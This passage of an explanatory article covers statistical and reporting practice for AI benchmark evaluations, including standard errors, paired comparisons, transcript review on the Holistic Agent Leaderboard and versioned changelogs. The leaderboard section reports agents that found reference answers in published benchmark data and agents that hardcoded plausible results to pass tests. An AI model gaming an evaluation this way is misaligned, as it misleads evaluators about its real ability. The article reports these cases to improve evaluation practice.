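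Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty from variation in the model's answers but not from the choice of items. Suppose a model always passes 60% of the items, never passes 20%, and passes the other 20% half of the time. Its average score is 70%. With 500 items, the 95% margin of error is ±4.0 points for one run and ±3.6 for five. An evaluator who treated the 2,500 attempts as separate items would report ±1.8, which is far too narrow. The correct method is to average the runs for each item first and then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages.

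Repeated runs are more useful for predicting what another evaluator will score on the same items. For this model, two single runs on the same 500 items would differ by less than about 3 points 95% of the time. An evaluator who gets 71% instead of 70% has therefore repeated the result, but one who gets 62% has probably used a different prompt, limit or setup.

#### Items that belong together

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one text or several bugs from one software project. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, made up of 100 shop policies with five customers each. A model that misreads a policy will probably fail more than one of the five items that depend on it, so the 500 results contain less information than 500 unrelated ones.

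If results within a policy have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is larger by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, and the interval widens from ±4 to ±7 points. The evaluator can account for the correlation without knowing its value by calculating one average per policy and treating the 100 averages as the data.

#### Two models on the same items

Suppose model A passes 370 of 500 items (74%) and model B passes 350 (70%). If each model had answered different items, the difference would be 4 ± 5.6 points, and B might well be the better model. But both answered the same items, so the evaluator can compare them item by item:

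| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 330 | 40 |
| A fails | 20 | 110 |

The 440 items on which the models had the same result don't help to tell them apart. On the other 60, A won 40 and B won 20. The standard error of the difference is

√(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)² / 500) / 500 = 0.0154

which gives 4 ± 3 points. This is good evidence that A is better on items of this kind. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur a little over 1% of the time. McNemar's test, which Yang, Hou and Yang use to compare judges, is based on this calculation. Readers can do it only if the evaluator publishes the result on every item, because the two averages alone don't contain the table.

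Testing many pairs produces false discoveries. Yang, Hou and Yang made 18 comparisons between successive judges. If there were no real differences and the tests were unrelated, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be about 60%. They applied a stricter threshold to allow for this, and only two of the 18 differences remained significant.

### Reading transcripts at scale

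The Holistic Agent Leaderboard puts much of this into practice for agents. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Earlier results were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks had results from the same agent setup for at least four of the models. The researchers therefore built one program to run all the benchmarks. They also released the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of calls to the models.

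Some of the scores are less informative than they look. On τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, for example, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Allowing more reasoning gave an equal or lower score in 21 of 36 comparisons, but this doesn't show that reasoning does harm. If reasoning had no effect, chance alone would produce lower scores in about half of the comparisons and ties in some others.

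The logs contained information that the scores did not. The researchers used Docent, a program in which language models search transcripts for behavior the user describes. They applied it to 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks and also examined τ-bench's airline tasks.

Agents sometimes passed without showing the ability that the benchmark is meant to test. On AssistantBench, which tests web search, agents found the reference answer in the benchmark's published data or in a research paper in eight cases. On two science benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote a plausible result directly into their code to pass the tests.

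Very different failures also received the same score. An agent that gives up on a booking and an agent that leaks the customer's credit card number both get zero. In the logs, agents sometimes booked flights with the wrong credit card, which would be a serious failure for a real airline but counts no more than any other failed task.

Other failures were partly due to the setup. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, but when there are so many of them, the score measures the setup as well as the model. AssistantBench's instructions were to return an empty answer if the agent couldn't find the information, while the agent software's instructions were to return an answer with a field set to "false". Some models then explained why they had no answer, and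 the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

The most serious problem Kapoor and colleagues found was that the prompt of an agent in τ-bench's official code contained examples from the benchmark's own tasks. The problem was not visible in the scores, and the team had already paid for the runs when they found it. They excluded that agent from their results.

People checked only transcripts that Docent had flagged, so the eight cases of found answers are a minimum. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Because the logs are public, other researchers can search them for behavior that nobody thought to look for at the time.

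Publishing transcripts can leak the benchmark's items, and often their solutions, into later training data. An evaluator who wants to keep using the items can share the transcripts with researchers on request and publish them once the benchmark is retired.

### A public record of changes

A benchmark that runs for years will change, and readers need to know which scores they can still compare. Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified has a dated note for each version of its setup:

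| Version | Date | Change | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | February 12, 2026 | New agent software, environments and token limits | Large improvement, so Epoch retested key models |
| 2.0.1 | February 13, 2026 | Update of the software that runs the evaluation | None expected |
| 2.0.2 | February 13, 2026 | Two more agent programs, new tools for newer OpenAI models, and a correction to how it counted Google models' tokens | None expected |
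| 2.0.3 | March 6, 2026 | Tidier rules for giving tools to newer OpenAI models | None expected |

The default graph leaves out scores from before version 2.0.0, so that readers don't mistake the effect of the improved setup for progress by the models. The weak point is that "none expected" is only a judgement. Rerunning one model on a small sample after each change would test that judgement with little compute.

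Epoch also reports which SWE-bench Verified items it uses. It leaves out 16 of the 500 because they don't run reliably on its machines. This could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model passed all of the other items and none of the 16. In practice the effect is much smaller. For example, GPT-5 Mini's result on a related leaderboard would change from 59.9% to 59.8%. Other developers have left out different numbers of items (OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5), so two SWE-bench Verified scores don't always come from the same set of items.

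### A reporting checklist

A report that lets others regrade, rerun and interpret an evaluation contains:

- the items, including which ones the evaluator left out and why;
- the exact prompt, and the model's version, date, reasoning level, temperature and token limit;
- the test setup, including tools, network access and what happens to old messages, with a separate score for each setup;
- the grading code or the judge's full instructions;
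- for a judge, its version, its error rates against hand labels and the number of verdicts that the program could not read;
- the number of items, groups and runs per item, with a 95% interval;
- for a comparison of two models, the difference on the same items with its own interval;
- the cost of the run;
- the result on every item, with the answers, verdicts and transcripts, or a way for researchers to get them;
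- a dated list of changes that says which older scores are still comparable.
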